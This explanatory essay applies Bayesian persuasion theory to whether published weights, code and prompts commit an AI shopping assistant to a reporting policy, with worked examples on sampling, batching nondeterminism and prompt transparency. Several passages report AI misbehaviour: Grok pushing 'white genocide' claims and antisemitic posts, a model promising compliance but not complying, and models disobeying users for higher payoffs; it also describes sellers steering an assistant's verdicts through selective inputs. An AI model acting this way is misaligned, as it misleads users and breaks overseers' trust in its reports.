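# Whether published weights, code and prompts commit an AI system to a reporting policy

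## What does it mean to commit to a reporting policy?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how a sender can influence a receiver's decision by choosing what information the receiver will get. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set it out using the example of a prosecutor (the sender) who designs an investigation and a judge (the receiver) who reads the result and then convicts or acquits. The model differs from older accounts of strategic communication by assuming commitment: before learning the facts, the sender chooses how its messages will depend on them, the receiver sees that choice, and the sender then sticks to it. This assumption is demanding, and Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, call the sender's commitment power "questionable" in many applications.

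An AI system that writes reports seems unusually well suited to be a committed sender. A human adviser can promise to report in a certain way and then change their mind. An AI system's output comes from its weights, code and prompts, which its developer can publish for anyone to inspect. The model's commitment assumption has more than one part, and whether publication satisfies it depends on what those parts are.

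### A seller, a buyer and a recommendation

Suppose a seller runs an AI assistant that examines a product and shows the buyer one of two messages, "recommended" or "not recommended". 30% of products are good and 70% are bad. The assistant can tell them apart, but the buyer cannot. The buyer earns 1 for a right decision (buying a good product or declining a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. The seller earns 1 whenever the buyer buys, regardless of quality.

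In the model, the quality of the product is the state, ω, and the word on the screen is the message, m. The seller is the sender because the seller decides how the assistant reports. A reporting policy is a rule π(m|ω) that gives the probability of each message in each state. Economists also call it a signal, an experiment or an information structure. The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, with good products replacing guilty defendants and purchases replacing convictions.

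A buyer who knows the policy can work out how likely the product is to be good once the message has arrived. This probability is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(good | m) = 0.3 × π(m|good) / [0.3 × π(m|good) + 0.7 × π(m|bad)]

The posterior is the probability that buying is the right decision, so the buyer buys only if it is at least 50%. At exactly 50% the buyer is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the buyer then takes the action the sender prefers.

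With no message, the posterior stays at 30% and the buyer never buys. If the assistant always tells the truth, the buyer buys every good product and no bad one, so the purchase rate is 30%. The seller can sell more by having the assistant recommend every good product and also recommend a bad one with probability q. The posterior after a recommendation is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). The buyer follows the recommendation as long as this is at least 0.5, which holds when q is at most 3/7. At q = 3/7, the assistant recommends all of the good products (30% of the total) and 3/7 of the bad ones (another 30%), so the purchase rate is 60%.

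No policy can make the buyer buy more than 60% of the time. Messages can move the buyer's belief up or down, but averaged over all messages it must equal the 30% that the buyer started with. If the buyer buys with probability p, and holds a belief of at least 50% each time, the average belief is at least 0.5p. So 0.5p cannot exceed 0.3, and p cannot exceed 0.6. The buyer isn't fooled, because they act on the messages knowing both the policy and why the seller chose it.

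The table shows what happens as the assistant recommends more of the bad products, always alongside every good one.

| Share of bad products recommended (q) | Posterior after a recommendation | Purchase rate | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 100% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 51.7% | 58% | 0.72 |
| 3/7, about 0.429 | 50% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 48.8% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 (every product) | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |

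The seller's best policy leaves the buyer no better off than a buyer who ignores the assistant and always declines. It also leaves no room for error, since at 0.45 sales drop from 60% to nothing. When real people are indifferent, they do what the sender wants less often than the theory assumes. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports that in two other laboratory studies of the model, receivers with a posterior of 50% chose what the sender wanted only about half the time. In the paper's own experiment, the most profitable policy for senders hid information but was slightly more truthful than the theoretical optimum. The 60% is therefore best read as an upper limit on sales.

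### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Without the commitment, the seller chooses its message after seeing the product, and sending any message is free. Economists call this cheap talk. A buyer who believed in the 3/7 policy would buy on every recommendation, so a seller with a bad product would always recommend it. Every product would then be recommended, and the posterior would fall back to 30%.

Choosing different words does not help the seller. In any equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone, the seller sends only the messages most likely to produce a purchase, whether the product is good or bad, because a sale is worth the same either way. All the messages in use must therefore produce a purchase with the same probability. But the buyer's posterior probabilities that the product is good average 30% across those messages, so at least one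 message leaves the posterior below 50%, and the buyer then declines for certain. The shared purchase probability is therefore zero. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) states the same result for the courtroom, where the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

Cheap talk can sometimes convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which introduced the original model, shows that the sender in effect reports a range in which the truth lies, and that reports are in a sense more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Talk achieves nothing in the example because the seller wants a sale in every state and the buyer has only two actions.

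Sellers can often show evidence as well as make claims. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk the sender can lie without direct penalty (Kartik 2008, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). An audited financial statement, one of the examples in Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, is meant to be verifiable evidence. Suppose the seller in the running example holds a certificate for every good product and cannot forge one. The seller shows every certificate, the buyer treats a missing one as proof of a bad product, and sales come to 30%, as they would if the seller always reported truthfully. Economists call the general argument unravelling: each seller wants to be distinguished from those with worse products, so the buyer can infer that a seller who discloses nothing has a poor product. *Persuasion with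 Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang 2025) notes that this argument can fail when the receiver has few actions to choose from, because a good seller may not mind sending the same message as some worse ones if the buyer still buys. That cannot happen in the running example because only 30% of products are good.

The buyer thus learns more under commitment than under cheap talk, which conveys no information, but less than under verifiable disclosure, which conveys full information. Fréchette and colleagues tested this by having senders choose a policy for reporting the colour of a ball and then, with a known probability, letting them revise the message in private. As commitment grew stronger, messages became more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only conceal. Both effects were smaller than the theory predicts. In the published version, Fréchette,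 Lizzeri and Perego (2022) attribute the gap to "commitment blindness" in some senders. A committed assistant is not necessarily honest, since the one described here openly recommends three of every seven bad products.

### Fixed, known and used

Kamenica and Gentzkow write that "Receiver observes Sender's choice of the signal", where the signal is the reporting policy, and that "Sender cannot distort or conceal information" once the result is in. They also assume that the sender chooses the policy before learning the state. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, similarly divide commitment into three conditions: the sender chooses a policy before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then draws its messages from it. These conditions also apply to the seller and the buyer.

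- Fixed: the seller settles the policy before the assistant learns whether the product is good.
- Known: the buyer knows the policy, including the figure of 3/7.
- Used: the message on the buyer's screen comes from that policy.

Whether a reporting policy binds the sender is a separate question from whether the receiver knows the policy. A seller may have a policy that nobody can change but that the buyer has never seen. A buyer may also have read the whole policy and still receive a message that the policy did not produce. Zhang and Li (2026) distinguish these cases when they compare related models in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*. In one model, the policy is fully binding but opaque to the receiver. In another, the sender announces the policy, but it binds only with some probability.

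Commitment can also fail because of timing. Suppose the seller publishes a policy and follows it, but chooses it after learning that this product is bad. The choice of policy is then a clue to the state. Titova and Zhang describe earlier work on senders who choose this late. In that setting, an outcome can be an equilibrium if the receiver is willing to go along with it and the sender does at least as well in each state as by revealing that state. Both the 60% outcome and the truthful 30% outcome meet these conditions, so a seller who chooses late may still sell to 60% of buyers but can no longer count on it.

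Arieli and Stewart divide the commitment assumption differently, into a public choice of policy, full disclosure of the results, and a bar on faking them. They then keep only the bar on faking. Their sender tests a product in private, as many times as circumstances allow, and shows the receiver whichever results it likes. In their example, half of all products are good, and the buyer needs a posterior of 75% to adopt one. The seller repeats the same test and shows a single favourable result if it ever gets one. The test is strict enough that a buyer who allows for the hidden retries arrives at exactly 75%, and two thirds of buyers adopt the product, just as they would under full commitment. Under some conditions, including that the seller can always run at least one test, evidence that nobody can fake may therefore stand in for commitment. A bare recommendation is not evidence of that sort,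 because a seller can attach the word "recommended" to a bad product. If an assistant only recommends, something else has to ensure that its messages come from the policy.

Institutions sometimes meet the conditions in practice. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and departing from the registered design makes the study invalid. Registration fixes the design and makes it public, and the threat of invalidity gives researchers a reason to follow it. US law partly commits prosecutors by requiring them to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A soft drink maker that holds a public taste test needs no such rule, because the audience sees both the test and its outcome.

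### Why the receiver needs a probability

The seller's best policy is to recommend each bad product with probability 3/7. Optimal policies generally involve randomisation when commitment is valuable. Kamenica and Lin study settings with finitely many states and actions, and call a policy partitional if it always sends the same message in a given state. They prove that, for all preferences of the two parties except a set of measure zero, commitment has no value to the sender if and only if a partitional policy is optimal. The exceptions include preferences that depend on an exact coincidence of payoffs.

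One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the best committed policy is partitional and each of its messages leaves the receiver with one clearly best action. Suppose also that in some state the sender would prefer an action that a different message triggers. The sender could then have committed to sending that other message in that state with a very small probability. The receiver would still respond to each message in the same way, because each action was clearly best, and the sender would gain. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best one. The sender therefore never wants to switch to another of the policy's messages after learning the state, and would send the same messages without commitment, so cheap talk yields the same payoff. For the other direction, Kamenica and Lin show that whenever cheap talk can match the committed payoff, it can generically do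 so without randomising.

If 70% of products were good, for instance, the assistant could recommend everything and the buyer would buy everything, so a promise would add nothing. With two actions and a large number of states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible preference profiles. The theorem still allows commitment to help a sender who may not randomise. A seller committed to a deterministic rule would choose to tell the truth and would sell to 30% of buyers, whereas with cheap talk it would sell to none.

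A deterministic rule can serve as randomisation if it depends on details that are irrelevant to the decision. Kamenica and Lin use the example of a school whose grades depend partly on attributes that matter neither to employers nor to the school's interest in placing its students. The grading scheme is deterministic, but to an employer who sees only the grade it works like a lottery. In the same way, the assistant could recommend a bad product whenever its serial number has certain final digits. A buyer could read that rule and still not know what to do, because the decision depends on what share of bad products the rule recommends. So where commitment is worth having, the receiver must usually know a probability and not just a rule. In the example, the buyer has to know whether that probability is above or below 3/7 (about 0.43), so 0.40 and 0.45 call for opposite responses to the same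 recommendation.

### What developers publish

The model inside an AI assistant is typically a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and training adjusts them until the network produces the outputs the developer wants. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, together determine what the network computes. In a language model, the input is a text and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights therefore imply a definite probability that the reply to a given product description will be "recommended". This looks very much like the reporting policy π(m|ω), which can also be random.

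An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer has not released the training data or training code. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, such models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the strongest open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Developers can also publish the source code and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text each time.

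Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which they consider a danger because users can get round its built-in safeguards. The same permanence seems to help a seller commit to a reporting policy. The seller cannot alter the buyer's copy of the weights, and the buyer can run that copy on any product description before deciding how much a recommendation is worth. In this respect, a published model resembles a registered trial, whose design is on public file before the first result. However, the message the buyer acts on normally comes from the seller's computer, where the weights are one of several components.

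## What do published weights, code and prompts fix?

So far the assistant has simply known whether a product was good. A real one receives a text about the product, such as a test result. A buyer who has downloaded the weights can find the probability of "recommended" for any such text, but needs the probability of "recommended" for a good or a bad product. To get from one to the other, let K(x|ω) be the probability that a product of quality ω leads to the input x, and let P(m|x) be the probability that the assistant, as the seller runs it, answers x with the message m. The reporting policy adds up the possibilities over all inputs:

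π(m|ω) = Σₓ K(x|ω) · P(m|x)

Suppose the seller tests each product once and enters the result. Good products always pass, bad ones pass 20% of the time, and the assistant recommends exactly the products that passed. Then π(recommended|bad) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. All the randomness in this policy comes from K, since the assistant follows a fixed rule. The formula holds as long as x contains everything about the product that reaches the system, including any web pages the assistant looks up.

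### From weights to messages

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask when researchers can draw sound conclusions from a language model, which is much the same problem as the buyer's. By their definition, an open-weight model comes with its weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units, or tokens, that the network processes), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to obtain its whole probability distribution for any input. Together these fix the probability of every possible next token.

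Published weights, code and prompts don't fix which token the software picks. Most such software has a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each message is a single token, good products are always recommended, and the weights give "recommended" a probability of 42% for every bad product. At temperature 1 the assistant recommends 42% of bad products, just under the limit of 3/7 (42.9%), so the buyer follows its recommendations. At temperature 2 the share rises to 46% and the buyer stops buying. At temperature 0 the software always picks the likelier token, so the assistant never recommends a bad product. The same weights therefore produce a profitable policy at temperature 1, a useless one at temperature 2 and an honest one at temperature 0. Michaelov and colleagues note that operators of closed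 models generally do not state how they pick tokens.

The rest of the serving setup also matters. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a commercial system may add system prompts, filters, web search, knowledge bases, hidden reasoning steps and adjustments for individual users, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. A filter that discards the first "not recommended" and draws again would raise the 42% to 66% (1 − 0.58²). To fix P, the seller would have to publish the weights and all of these components in a form the buyer can interpret, and then run what it published.

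### Who chooses the inputs

Published weights, code and prompts do not fix K. Suppose the seller publishes everything behind P, and the assistant still recommends exactly those products whose input shows a passed test. The seller can test each product several times and enter only the best result. Good products pass every time, but a bad product also passes at least one of n independent tests with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

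| Tests per product | Bad products recommended | Posterior after a recommendation | All products recommended | Average payoff of a buyer who follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 36% | 54.3% | 55.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 46.8% | 64.2% | 0.66 |

A buyer who has studied the published system and assumes one test per product will believe that a recommended product is good with probability 68%, and will buy. If the seller actually runs three tests, this buyer averages a payoff of 0.66, less than the 0.70 from never buying. The seller sells to 64% of buyers because they are wrong about the policy; if they knew it, the seller could sell to at most 60%. The weights have not changed, and each recommendation is the correct output of the published system for the input it received.

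The buyer in Arieli and Stewart's example is not misled, because the buyer allows for hidden retesting. But how much to allow for it depends on how strict the test is and how often the seller can repeat it, and the weights contain neither piece of information.

The seller can also influence the result without hiding any evidence, because models respond to the form of their input. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that reordering the answer options flipped between 38% and 73% of small models' answers to questions about social groups, while changing the random seed flipped about 0.5%. In *Judged in Company* (2026), grading items together changed 12.8% of the verdicts of a model with eight billion weights, while the trivial edit of renaming keys in the prompt changed 1.1%. A seller could search for the order of options, or the set of products graded alongside its own, that makes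 a poor product look best.

The comparison with a registered clinical trial therefore applies to only part of the policy. Registration fixes how researchers will gather evidence, whereas published weights fix how a system responds to evidence someone has already gathered and selected.

### Published prompts and closed weights

Some developers publish a system prompt but keep their weights private. The prompt is part of the text that the network processes, so a reader can work out P from it only if they also know how the network responds to that text. For example, a prompt could instruct the assistant to recommend every good product and 40% of bad ones. The assistant might instead recommend 45% of bad ones, and that difference determines whether the buyer should follow its recommendations. The actual rate depends on weights that the buyer cannot run.

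The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares seven AI companies. Only Anthropic and xAI had published prompts for their leading models. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released weights but not the prompts used in their own hosted services, so outsiders could run these companies' models without knowing how the companies ran them.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started publishing its prompts after a public embarrassment. On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company then posted its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

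Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had just changed the public prompt, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI instead blamed a code update that it said had added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One of the lines xAI held responsible told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, observed that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand.

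Anyone relying on the GitHub page therefore had the wrong text, and even the right text might not have been enough to show what the system would do. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI says that it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. The company had both the prompt and the weights but still had to run the system to learn what the prompt did. In another case, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI traced this behaviour to the model's reasoning and added a line to the prompt that told the model to rely on its own analysis, Willison reports.

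Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps the older versions online, so readers can see when a rule changes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions it does not publish. Updates to these prompts also do not apply to the interface other companies use to build products on Claude. A seller that built a shopping assistant that way would have to publish its own prompt for readers to see the assistant's rules.

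Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a gap in the published prompt by asking Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations. The prompt did not mention the tool, but the model described detailed rules for it and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. The same article shows that a published prompt can also reveal much about how a model will reply. The prompt includes a sample reply that declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the sample request, the model gave a nearly identical answer that also offered the axolotl.

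Few instructions come with a script like that, and models follow ordinary instructions unevenly. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that models often broke rules in the system prompt even when nothing in the conversation conflicted with them. Models are also less likely to follow every rule when there are many. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 checkable rules for writing a short essay, and once there were 80 rules, almost no response satisfied them all. A reader therefore can't reliably predict a particular reply from a long prompt, although the model may still follow most of the rules most of the time.

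Models follow the system's rule less reliably when the user contradicts it. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), most of the standard methods tested followed the rule less than 15% of the time when the user repeated a contrary instruction over two turns and the prompt did not strongly insist on the rule. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that a model can fail in several ways, such as overlooking the instruction that should take priority, ranking the instructions wrongly, or reasoning correctly but still writing a reply that breaks the rule.

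The same prompt can also produce quite different policies in different models. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether models follow a user's instructions when disobeying would earn a higher payoff in the task. About 58% of the models complied fully and about 17% did not comply at all, and both groups included models of similar size and capability.

Asking the model whether it will comply is not a reliable check. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, agreed in all ten runs to follow an instruction about how to carry out a task but followed it in none.

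### Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose now that the seller has published everything behind P and set the temperature to 0, so that the same input should always produce the same message. On ordinary servers the message often still varies, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

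Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, identifies this as the main reason the same request gets different answers. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same outputs both times, but no user can see or control what the others send.

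The company asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

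Rounding changes the choice of token only where the two leading candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices (0.19%), all of them near-ties. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the 16-bit formats common in practice, it changed none. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one early change can alter everything that follows. In the same study, before any training to reduce the problem, 54% of complete answers to school maths problems differed somewhere between single and batched runs.

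For models that reason at length, the chip type, number of chips and batch size can affect whether the final answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 combinations of these settings, with the models always picking the most likely token. In the worst case, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy was the same in all 12.

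The assistant in the example gives only a verdict, and verdicts are more stable than wording. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changed a model's decision to refuse or comply with a request. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%. These figures may be too high because they come from automated scoring. In a related test of three small models, a manual check of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

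Even the highest of these rates would barely affect the buyer's calculation. If 2.39% of bad products switched, all of them from "not recommended" to "recommended", a policy that recommends 40% of bad products would recommend 42.4%, still below the limit of 3/7 (42.9%). Only a seller who had set the policy at or very near that limit could lose every sale to such a change. Batching is a bigger problem for a buyer who wants to check a particular message by running the model again, since batching alone could cause a mismatch.

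Compressing the weights affects a model's decisions more than changing the batch size does. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested a small model on 2,294 decisions. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of them. Rounding the weights to 4 bits altered 253, or 11%. A buyer who downloads the full-precision weights needs to know whether the seller runs them at that precision.

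### Degrees of openness

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with the parts needed to compute its output probabilities. The most open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also come with their training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Openness describes individual models more than companies. For example, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists Google among the providers of open weights because of its Gemma models, although its Gemini models are closed.

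| What the buyer might want | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open | Needed to know the reporting policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture, tokenizer, code to run them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for P |
| The seller's prompts, sampling settings, tools, filters and numerical precision | Rarely | Only if the seller publishes them | Only if the seller publishes them | Yes, for P |
| How the seller selects and presents the evidence | No | No | No | Yes, for K |
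| Training data, training code, checkpoints | No | No | Yes | No, but they help in testing and explaining it |

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, so what a buyer learns about it remains true. Operators of closed models can change them under the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which performance at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023.

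The step from open-weight to fully open adds much less to the buyer's knowledge of the policy. Two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same probabilities, whatever their training data. Someone who wants to repeat the training or explain why the model favours certain products needs the data and the training code.

Training data can still matter indirectly when the buyer tries to measure the policy. Suppose the buyer tests the model on public descriptions of products whose quality is already known. If those descriptions and the verdicts on the products were in the training data, the model may have memorised them and may respond differently to new products. Michaelov and colleagues warn that such overlap can drastically change a model's behaviour on a test. The buyer can search a fully open model's training data for the test items. If the model is only open-weight, the buyer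 can avoid the problem by writing new descriptions, if they can find out which of those products are good.

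## Is a fixed policy a commitment if the receiver cannot read it?

Suppose the seller freezes everything that determines its reporting policy: the weights, the prompts, the settings and the way it tests products. From then on nobody can alter the system, and every message comes from it. But the buyer cannot examine the system and has only the seller's word for what the policy is.

In a one-off encounter, a seller gains nothing from a fixed policy that the receiver cannot read, because it leaves both sides with the same incentives as cheap talk.

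### Why an unread policy works like cheap talk

Let μ(ω) be the probability of state ω before any message arrives. The receiver responds to each message in some way. Given that response, let u(m, ω) be the sender's expected payoff from sending message m in state ω. A policy π then earns the sender, on average,

U(π) = Σ μ(ω) · π(m|ω) · u(m, ω), summed over all states and messages.

A receiver who cannot read the policy can respond only to the message, so the sender's payoff u(m, ω) from sending message m in state ω is the same whichever policy the sender picks. The sender's expected payoff is therefore a sum with a separate part for each state, and the sender can maximise each part on its own. The best policy uses, in each state, only the messages with the highest u(m, ω). A sender who chose freely after learning the state would pick from the same messages. In both cases the receiver has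 to guess the sender's policy and then apply Bayes' rule. Fixing a policy that the receiver cannot read therefore gives the same equilibria as choosing the message after learning the state.

If the receiver can read the policy, u also depends on π, and the sum no longer splits by state. How the assistant reports on bad products then affects how the buyer responds to "recommended", and so affects sales of good products. Commitment is valuable because of this link between states.

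In the running example, suppose the buyer trusts that the frozen assistant recommends 3/7 of bad products, and so buys whatever it recommends. The share of products bought is then 0.3 + 0.7q, where q is the share of bad products recommended. This is 60% at q = 3/7 but 100% at q = 1, so the seller would have frozen a system that recommends everything. A buyer who realizes this ignores the recommendation and never buys. A seller who froze q = 3/7 also sells nothing, because the buyer cannot tell that system from one with q = 1.

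Lin and colleagues describe cheap talk in the same terms: the receiver does not know the sender's policy in advance, and the policy matters only when someone works out the equilibrium. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* with the older, more general point that a useful commitment must be irreversible and the other side must reliably learn of it. Freezing the assistant makes its policy irreversible but does not ensure that the receiver learns of it.

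The proof assumes that the buyer uses the assistant once and that nobody later detects what the policy was. If buyers could learn the policy from repeated use, or a regulator could fine the seller for it afterwards, the seller's payoff would depend on the policy as a whole, so the sum would not split.

The sender must also be the one who chooses the policy, with a free choice in every state. Suppose instead that only two assistants exist, one truthful and one that recommends 40% of bad products, and that the buyer knows this. The seller picks the second. The buyer can follow its recommendations without reading anything, since a recommended product is good with probability 51.7%, and the purchase rate is 58%. Likewise, if a developer with no stake in sales built the assistant, the buyer should consider the developer's motives, not the seller's.

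Finally, the proof requires that the sender be able to send any message in any state. It therefore covers a bare recommendation, which the seller can attach to any product, but not Arieli and Stewart's model, in which the sender cannot fake test results. That sender can do as well as under full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" action, which the sender never prefers to the actions it is trying to bring about. In the running example, declining to buy is such an action.

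### Reading with occasional errors

A receiver may be able to read a policy, but only imperfectly. A published prompt may be out of date, as xAI's was. Even a small error rate could eliminate the sender's benefit from commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that in games where one player moves first and another responds, even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

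Huck and Müller tested this claim in the laboratory using a simple game. The leader chooses S or C, and then the follower chooses S or C. The table gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader's choice. If the follower sees that choice, the leader should pick S and earn 4.80. If the follower does not see it, the leader earns 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower does. Both then choose C, and the leader earns 3.20.

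Now suppose the follower receives a signal about the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always chooses S. The follower would be certain of S, would treat any signal of C as an error, and would choose S regardless, so the leader could switch to C and earn 6.40. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both choose C, just as if there were no signal. The argument holds for any error rate above zero, provided that every signal can follow every move and that the follower has a single best response to each move.

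Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that his game always has an equilibrium with some randomisation whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a real C or an error, so the follower cannot dismiss it as an error. The follower always chooses S after a signal of S, but only 49% of the time after a signal of C, which is enough to discourage the leader from choosing C more often. The leader earns about 4.78, compared with 4.80 under full commitment.

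Theory alone does not determine which equilibrium people would play. Van Damme and Hurkens's method for selecting among equilibria picks the one near full commitment. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) cites a study by Oechssler and Schlag in which almost all of the learning and evolutionary processes examined led to the other outcome, where the leader gains nothing from moving first.

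Huck and Müller ran their experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three versions, in which the signal of the leader's decision had an error rate of 0, 1% or 10%. Half the students were leaders and half were followers, and each played five rounds, each against a different opponent. In the versions with errors, the leader hid the decision inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn, which determined whether the signal on the outside was right. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

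| Error rate | Leaders | Rounds | Chose S in the first round | Chose S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 | 3 | 9 |

With 10% errors, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's result suggests, but most had moved to S by the end. Followers mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual choice. In the versions with errors, they responded to a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to exploit this. The published version of the study, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

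The groups were small, and the game was much simpler than reading a reporting policy. The errors were also random, whereas a seller who writes an unchecked description of its own assistant can say whatever it likes about the policy, so the description is itself cheap talk. The experiment still suggests that a rare, accidental error in an otherwise reliable description need not make buyers ignore it.

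### Noise at the seller's best policy

Bagwell's theorem does not carry over directly to the seller's best policy, because at q = 3/7 the buyer has two best responses to a recommendation, buying and declining. Suppose the seller can install either the 3/7 policy or one that recommends everything, and the buyer has a 1% chance of misreading which one is installed. The buyer follows recommendations unless the reading indicates the policy that recommends everything. The purchase rate is 59.4% with the 3/7 policy and 1% with the other, so the seller installs the 3/7 policy. The buyer expects this but loses nothing by declining after a wrong reading, since the two actions are equally good at 3/7. The seller keeps nearly all of the benefit of commitment, and neither side randomises.

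That equilibrium depends on an exact tie. If the seller's options are instead q = 0.40 and recommending everything, a buyer who is sure the seller chose 0.40 strictly prefers to follow the recommendation, whatever the reading shows. Bagwell's argument then applies, and there are no sales in equilibrium without randomisation. Van Damme and Hurkens's reply also applies, because in one equilibrium with randomisation the seller recommends everything about one time in 2,000, and a buyer who gets a bad reading still follows the recommendation 57% of the time. The purchase rate is 57.8%, compared with 58% with perfect reading.

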